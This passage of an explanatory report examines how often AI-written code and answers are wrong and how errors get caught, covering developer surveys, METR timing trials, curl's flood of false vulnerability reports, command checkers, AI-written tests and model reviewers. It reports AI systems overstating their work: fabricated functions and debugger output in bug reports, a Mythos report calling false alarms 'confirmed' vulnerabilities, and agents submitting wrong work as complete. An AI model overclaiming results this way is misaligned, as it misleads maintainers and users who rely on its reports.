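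The blog post also presents the 29% as a fall from 40% in earlier years. Even with the right figure, some of that fall may come from a change in the question. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the 2025 version added a neutral option, which shifted the other answers.

The word "encountered" also covers any frequency, so a developer who got one nearly right answer all year could tick the same box as one who gets them daily. Developers can find AI code slow to debug and still save time overall, and 69% of the people who used AI agents in 2025 agreed that agents had made them more productive.

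The survey has tens of thousands of respondents, but they are not a random sample of programmers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that they choose to take part and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Programmers who have replaced the site with a chatbot are less likely to see the invitation, which could make the results too negative about AI. Stack Overflow also licenses its archive to AI developers as "verified" knowledge, so it benefits from the message that AI answers need checking.

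In a survey by Atlassian, which makes project management software, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% in one year to 26% in the next, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output. AI models improved over that year, so worse tools are unlikely to explain the fall. Developers may have become more realistic about their savings, or the survey may have reached different people.

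### Timing the same developers with and without AI

Developers can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. The best evidence for this is a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

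Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. At these rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, and the developer would believe it had taken about 48.

The researchers also labelled screen recordings to see where the time went. In the 44 AI-assisted tasks with usable recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, or roughly 6 of those 71 minutes. These 6 minutes don't explain half of the 11 extra minutes, because the 11 minutes are a net increase, after subtracting the time AI saved on writing code and looking things up.

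The 9% probably understates the time lost to faulty output. The researchers counted prompting, waiting, and testing code separately, and developers spent some of that time on attempts they then threw away. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and started again without it.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. They also rejected or rewrote working code that didn't suit the project's style, so the acceptance rate doesn't measure how often the AI was wrong. All of them said they had to modify AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Three-quarters said they read every line. Becker and colleagues list unreliable output as one of five likely reasons for the slowdown, along with over-optimism about AI and the size of the projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code.

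Another likely reason was that the developers knew their projects well. AI slowed them down more on familiar kinds of task and sometimes helped a lot on unfamiliar ones. One developer who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change, estimated that AI had saved three hours. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how AI affects beginners or people starting small projects from scratch.

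### Whether the slowdown lasted

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, using newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
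| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. The more serious problem is that the trial left out some developers and tasks. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer said they avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

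All of this removes the cases where AI helps most, so Becker and colleagues think the true speed-up is probably larger than the estimates, though they call their data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speed-up. A METR (2026) progress report from the same month uses stronger language, describing a "material acceleration" from recent models.

The slowdown of early 2025 has therefore probably ended, even for experienced people on large projects. It is less clear how the time spent on correction has changed, because the second trial reported total time per task and did not update the 9% figure. Even the total was hard to record, because some participants worked on something else while an agent ran.

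METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with a different design, in which everyone did the same task with a randomly assigned model. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures the improvement between models but can't show how much time either one saved or wasted.

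### More work for the reviewers

In most companies, a second developer reads each code change before it goes into the product. Time saved in writing code can be lost during this review, and a trial that times only the writer would not measure that loss.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) examined records of 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 companies. Because the companies adopted AI tools at different times, the researchers could compare how recent adopters changed with how other companies changed over the same period. Developers produced more code with both coding assistants and agents, but their companies' software output rose by less. After companies adopted agents, code reviews took longer and had more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of code changes for revision.

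This extra work was measured rather than recalled from memory, but it isn't a direct count of AI errors. Reviewers may send back more changes because the code has more mistakes, the changes are larger, or they trust AI code less and read it more carefully. The result fits what Atlassian's engineering leaders reported about correcting AI output, since the person who gets a draft from an agent in minutes may not be the one who finds its mistakes.

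### Seconds to write, hours to refute

The errors also harm people who never asked a chatbot anything, such as companies that get requests for features that exist only in a chatbot's answer and users who install a malicious package from a colleague's code. Stack Overflow's volunteers were among the first affected. By 5 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release, the site's moderators had banned answers written with it.

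The moderators said they imposed the ban because too many of the answers were wrong but looked good enough that only a careful reader who knew the subject could tell. People were posting them by the thousand, often without the knowledge or willingness to check them, and the volunteers who normally weed out bad answers couldn't keep up. The moderators called the ban temporary, but it became a standing rule. By 2025 it covered all generative AI tools, including their use to reword an answer a person had written.

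A false claim takes almost no effort to produce if nobody checks it first, and whoever receives it then has to check it. For a report of a vulnerability, a flaw that attackers could exploit, the maintainer has to find the code in question, work out whether an attacker could ever reach it, and try to reproduce the attack. If the attack fails, the maintainer still has to consider whether the report is wrong or the test was set up badly.

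Asking the sender for details may not help. Daniel Stenberg, who created the download tool curl and leads its development, found that people often passed his questions to a chatbot and sent back its apologies and further claims. Each round takes the sender a few seconds. In a talk covered in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), Stenberg said the maintainer ends up communicating with a proxy for a bot.

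Maintainers can't safely ignore such reports either. Stenberg estimates that curl runs in up to 30 billion places, including phones, cars and games consoles, so dismissing one true report could do far more damage than reading many false ones.

### curl's false reports

In May 2025 curl received a report of a "novel exploit" in its handling of HTTP/3. The report included a description of the test setup, a demonstration of the attack, and debugger output. The function it cited as the cause did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said he was inexperienced with such reports at the time and "wasted far too much time" on it.

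A search for the function's name would have quickly exposed this report. But the name came with evidence that used to take real work to produce, and maintainers had learned to take that kind of evidence seriously.

Stenberg estimated that one in six reports used to describe a real security flaw, but that only one in 20 to 30 did by early 2026. By those estimates, the curl team went from examining five false reports for every real flaw to examining between 19 and 29. Assuming, for illustration, that each false report took two hours to refute, the time spent on them per real flaw would have risen from 10 hours to between 38 and 58. Neither Stenberg nor Brockmeier gives a log of the actual hours.

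curl tried several defences. A form that asked whether the sender had used AI worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting it. Banned senders could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. Stenberg suspected that most of the senders were after the project's bug bounty, which paid from $500 for a minor flaw up to $10,000 for a critical one, and in January 2026 the project ended it. On 4 February he wrote that, on early data, this "may not make much difference".

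The false reports had nearly stopped within a few months anyway. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that they have been practically absent since the spring and objects to readers who assume curl still suffers from them. Every recent report has involved AI to some extent, but he describes them as typically accurate, though much too long. Ending the bounty may have helped after all, since a few days in February were too short a test. Better models are another likely cause, because the new reports often include a working demonstration of the flaw. Running a demonstration takes a maintainer much less work than checking a claim from its description alone.

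### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities

Strong models still overstate their findings. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was so good at finding security flaws that only selected organisations would get access at first. Someone with access ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code, and in May Stenberg received the report, which listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

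Stenberg and the rest of curl's security team spent several hours on the five. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl documents, one was a bug with no security consequences, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity.

All five findings described real features of the code, unlike the invented HTTP/3 function, but Mythos misjudged three or four of them, and the word "confirmed" did not help the team tell which. Five findings are too few to give an error rate, and curl was a hard test because other AI tools had already prompted between 200 and 300 fixes there in the previous eight to ten months. When few real flaws are left, even a good tool will raise a high proportion of false alarms.

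Stenberg adds that AI tools are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at judging severity, though he says the same of human reporters. Even when the flaw is real, someone on the security team has to correct those judgements.

Stenberg's workload has grown since the false reports disappeared. Reports now arrive more than once a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record for the project. Stenberg normally works about 50 hours a week on curl but was now working more, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. He spends most of that time writing patches and warnings for real flaws, so this work results from correct AI findings.

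## Tests of ways to catch the errors

A computer can check in a few milliseconds whether a program exists, while a careful review can take a person longer than writing the code would have. The quickest checks also catch the fewest kinds of error. The table lists the checks roughly from quickest to slowest.

| Check | An error it catches | An error that gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the name exist? | A package nobody has published | `tabula`, a real package that does a different job |
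| Does the manual list the flag? | `cp --dry-run` | `cp -n`, suggested to someone who wants a preview |
| Does the code run? | A call to a function that a newer version removed | `sort` putting 10 before 9 |
| Does it pass a test? | The same `sort`, if the test includes a 9 and a 10 | Any case the test leaves out or gets wrong |
| Does a second model or a person agree? | Sometimes, a misread question | Most mistakes that survived the earlier checks |

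In the survey by Latif and colleagues, 73% of the 116 developers said they checked AI-written code by running it and looking at the output. Only 27% said they used unit tests, which are small automated tests of single functions, and 21% had a colleague review the code.

### Checking a command against its help text

Althoubi, who measured how often edits by line number corrupt files, also built a checker that examines a shell command before it runs. It first has Bash read the command without executing it, which exposes syntax errors. It then checks that the program is installed and compares each flag with those in the program's help text and manual. It uses no language model, and once it has read a program's help text, a typical check takes under 3 milliseconds.

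The test set had 9,930 commands for 482 programs. Of these, 1,986 were valid examples from tldr, a collection of short command examples written by people. Althoubi planted errors in the rest, in four equal groups: programs that don't exist, broken syntax, invented long flags and invented short flags. The checker caught every error in the first two groups and 91.6% in each of the flag groups, or 95.8% of all the planted errors. It also marked 198 of the valid commands (10.0%) as wrong, in every case because it had failed to extract a real flag from the help text.

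About 30% of those false alarms involved a single hyphen followed by several letters. This form is ambiguous because `-name` is one option in `find`, but `-av` in `rsync` is short for `-a` and `-v`. When the checker skipped such cases, false alarms fell to 7.0% and it still caught 95.8% of the errors. The catch rate couldn't have fallen, because none of the planted errors had this form. But a model's errors might have it. Most of the terms in a `find` command look like `-name`, so a checker that skips this form would miss an invented one.

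Because the errors were planted, the 95.8% doesn't show how many of a chatbot's mistakes the checker would catch. It also gives the four kinds of error equal weight, although syntax errors are rare in AI-written code, so the 91.6% for flags is probably a better guide. Even that figure mostly reflects whether the checker could extract flags from a program's help text, which it could for 91.1% of the programs. Althoubi confirmed that the planted flags were invalid by checking that they didn't appear in the help text or manual, the same sources the checker uses. Althoubi also tried 42 commands from a Claude model, but all of them were valid.

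The checker also can't tell whether a valid command does what the user wanted, so it would pass the `find` command that deletes everything.

### Why most warnings would be false

Four-fifths of the test commands were invalid, so nearly all of the checker's warnings were right. In ordinary use most commands are probably valid, which changes the result. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 commands are invalid:

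- Invalid commands caught: 0.958 × 50 ≈ 48, leaving 2 missed
- Valid commands flagged: 0.07 × 950 ≈ 67
- Share of warnings that are right: 48 ÷ (48 + 67) ≈ 42%

So about two in five warnings would be right. The warnings would still be useful, because a developer who gets a false one only has to check the manual, and just 2 of the 885 commands without a warning would be invalid.

All 67 false alarms come from the flag check. The other two checks never flagged a valid command, so Althoubi suggests letting them block commands while the flag check only warns. If the 50 errors were split evenly among the four kinds, those two checks would block 25 commands, all correctly. The flag check would give 90 warnings, of which 23, about one in four, would be right. People who see that many false warnings may start to ignore the warnings.

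### Agents that run their own code

Running code exposes most calls to invented or removed functions. A tool that searches the documentation can prevent some of these errors before the code runs if it finds the right page, as the tests with security commands and cloud functions showed. But documentation doesn't show what a particular user intended, for example that they meant only the top folder.

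Coding agents can run code, write tests and fix what fails before they report back. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten recent agents on requests drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. The requests came in chains of 20, and the agent started each one with the code as it stood after the previous one. The agents submitted their work when they considered it done. Hidden tests then graded it, but the agents never saw the results.

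On average, the agents finished 51% of the chains with code that passed every hidden test, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. The average is low partly because even small failure rates add up over many requests. An agent that gets each request right 95% of the time will get 20 in a row right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Mistakes also led to further mistakes, since requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code.

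Cuadron and Gupta found that the agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of submitting wrong work as complete. In a separate experiment, four models wrote tests from only the description of a request. Only 30% to 56% of these test suites accepted the human developers' correct code.

### When one model writes the code and the tests

A test gives the code an input and compares the result with an expected answer. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) describes two ways an AI-written test can mislead. Its input may not trigger the bug, so wrong code passes, or its expected answer may be wrong, so correct code fails. A wrong expected answer can also match the buggy code's output, and then the test passes only as long as the code is wrong.

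*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example from a real Java project, a function that was supposed to check whether two pieces of text have the same characters. Java can store text in several forms, including `String` and `StringBuilder`, and the function wrongly returned "false" when it compared "abc" in one of these forms with "abc" in the other. A model given this code wrote a test that expected "false". The test passed on the buggy code and would have failed once somebody fixed the bug.

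Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how the presence of faulty code in a conversation affects the tests a model writes there. They collected faulty programs that five models had written, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The same models then wrote tests, either in the conversation that contained the faulty code or in a new one that contained only the task. Tests written in the original conversation caught 14% of the faults, and tests written in a new one caught 25%.

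Both figures are low partly because the researchers left out programs that crashed or failed more than half of the reference tests. The remaining faults were fairly subtle, the kind for which tests matter most.

The tests ran about 97% of the lines of code in both cases, so measuring coverage would not have revealed the difference. Tests written from the task alone often triggered the faulty behaviour less but caught more faults, probably because the other tests reached the bug but recorded its result as the expected answer. Asking the models to reason step by step before writing tests from the code didn't help.

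In practice, this means asking for tests in a new chat, without pasting in the code. If the user no longer has a description of the task, Zhao and colleagues propose having the model describe what the code is meant to do, then writing tests from that description alone. This produced the right test in the Java example. But a model can misread the same request twice, so an expected answer the user has worked out by hand is better evidence.

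It is worth examining a failing test before deleting it. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review, notes that filtering out tests that fail on the current code can discard the ones that expose its defects. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends deliberately breaking the code, for example by changing a `<` to a `>`, to see whether a test fails. This exposes tests that would pass whatever the code did, but it would not expose the test in the Java example, which fails when the code's output changes but expects the wrong answer.

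### Asking a model to review the answer

Vo and colleagues also tested two kinds of review on all 150 of their Bash tasks, most of which GPT-4o passed. In one, the model reviewed its own command and could revise it. In the other, a separate step analyzed what the command did, compared that with what the request required, and sent back comments. The table shows how many tasks each model got right when the researchers ran its commands.

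| Model | No review | Reviews its own command | Separate evaluation step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 113 | 116 | 122 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83 | 95 | 99 |
| Mistral Large | 98 | 102 | 107 |

Review helped overall, and the separate step helped more, but the gains were uneven. GPT-4o got one fewer of the 50 general tasks right after reviewing its own work, while Llama got 12 more of the 50 system administration tasks right with the separate step.

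Cuadron and Gupta found much worse results for newer models. Each of their ten models reviewed 1,090 wrong pieces of work and 1,090 correct ones, without knowing which model had written them. On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some accepted almost everything. Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, accepted 77% of the wrong work and rejected 8% of the correct work. GPT-6 Astra was much stricter, but it still accepted 40% of the wrong work, and it rejected 58% of the correct work.

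The two studies' results probably differ so much because they tested different kinds of errors. Vo and colleagues' models reviewed first attempts, including obvious failures. Cuadron and Gupta used only wrong work that an agent had already submitted as finished, so most of the mistakes that are easier to catch were gone. A second model is therefore more useful for checking a chatbot's untested answer than for checking code that has already passed its author's checks.

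If 50 of 1,000 pieces of work were wrong, Opus 5.5 would reject about 12 of those and 74 correct ones, so only about one rejection in seven would be right. The GPT models also accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong work, but only 37% to 52% of other models' wrong work.

In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) found that explicit instructions to decline when unsure did not reliably make four small open models hold back wrong programs. The programmers reviewing assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment also accepted about half of the wrong ones.

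Someone who has seen the code fail can offer more than a reviewer's opinion. When agents learned from an outside message only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair the work, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. The repairs also led to more chains in which a later change broke something that used to work.

Specific feedback helps more than repeated feedback. For the two models that Cuadron and Gupta tested this way, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of being told only that their work was wrong. "It put 10 before 9" is therefore a better reply to a chatbot than "that's wrong". Users also don't have to be certain before they object. When the researchers rejected correct work at random, about 98% of the unnecessary repairs left it working.

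### Marking the doubtful parts

A tool can highlight the parts of a program most likely to be wrong, as a spelling checker does, instead of judging the whole program. One method is to highlight words to which the model gave a low probability. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this with 30 programmers in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* and found no benefit over code without highlights. A low probability often means only that the model could have chosen any of several suitable names.

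Highlighting the words that programmers were likely to change made people faster. But the researchers had predicted those changes from other programmers' edits to the same three pieces of code. The result shows that accurate highlights help, but not how to produce them for new code.

Later work confirms that the probabilities predict errors poorly. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared 17 measures of uncertainty, including the model's probabilities, disagreement between repeated answers, and a language model's rating of the code. Even the best measure for each model and benchmark ranked a failing program as riskier than a passing one only 60% to 70% of the time.

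Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, looked for the faulty lines themselves. They had stronger models repair GPT-4o's failed programs with as few changes as possible, and counted the changed lines as faulty. In one program, the only change needed was to a single `>=`. They then tested how often various methods ranked a faulty line as more doubtful than a sound one:

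| Method | Faulty line ranked as more doubtful |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's own probabilities | 61% |
| Comparing several answers to the same request | 72% |
| Asking the model to rate each line | 75% |
| Probe trained on a second model's internal state | 78% |

Asking for a rating of each line did almost as well as the probe and needs no special software. But when Gros and Devanbu trained probes on programming exercises and then applied them to functions from real projects, the figure for GPT-4o's code fell to between 63% and 66%. Klassert's probes had the same problem.

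Highlights may be more useful when they come with explanations. In *HiLDe*, Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that highlights a word only if the model's uncertainty about it was high and a second model classifies an alternative as significantly changing what the code does. Clicking on the word shows the alternatives with a short explanation of each. For a function that scrambles passwords before storing them, the alternatives included stronger methods and an invented function labelled invalid.

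Eighteen programmers, most of them students, each did two security-related tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant based on the same model. Their code contained an average of 2.7 vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.9 without it, a reduction of 31%. They took an average of 76 seconds to accept a suggestion with HiLDe, compared with 36 seconds without it. The extra attention may explain part of the benefit, since the study didn't test HiLDe's highlights, alternatives and explanations separately. The researchers had chosen tasks on which the model tended to write insecure code.

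HiLDe didn't help with every flaw. In a task about restricting access to one folder, no one using HiLDe fully closed a loophole involving links to files elsewhere. The only participant who closed it used the ordinary assistant and had consulted the documentation.

### Checking one command by hand

Suppose a shop keeps its orders in a file called orders.txt, one per line, and the owner wants to know how many are for pens. A chatbot suggests `grep -c pen orders.txt`. The owner can check the command on a Mac or Linux computer without knowing `grep`.

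1. **Does the program exist?** Typing `command -v grep` prints a location such as `/usr/bin/grep`, so it does.
2. **Does the manual list the flag?** Typing `man grep` opens the manual, which lists `-c` and explains that it counts matching lines. That fits, because each order has its own line.
3. **Does it run?** The command only reads the file, so trying it is safe. It prints 212, which seems plausible. A command that changes or deletes files should first run on a copy of the folder.
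4. **Is the result right?** Without `-c`, the command prints the lines it counted. The owner sees pencils among them, because "pencil" contains "pen".

The first three steps did not catch the wrong answer. The owner caught it in the fourth because she or he looked at the lines that made up the total and could tell pencils from pens.

The manual also lists `-w`, which matches whole words only, so `grep -cw pen orders.txt` leaves out the pencils. But it also leaves out "pens", which the first command had counted, and both commands miss "Pen" with a capital letter. Printing the matches doesn't show the orders a command missed, so the owner has to find those by counting a page of the original file by hand and comparing.

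This kind of check doesn't help when the user can't recognise a wrong result. In the security experiment with Codex, for example, the output of the insecure message-signing code would not have shown a non-expert that anything was wrong.
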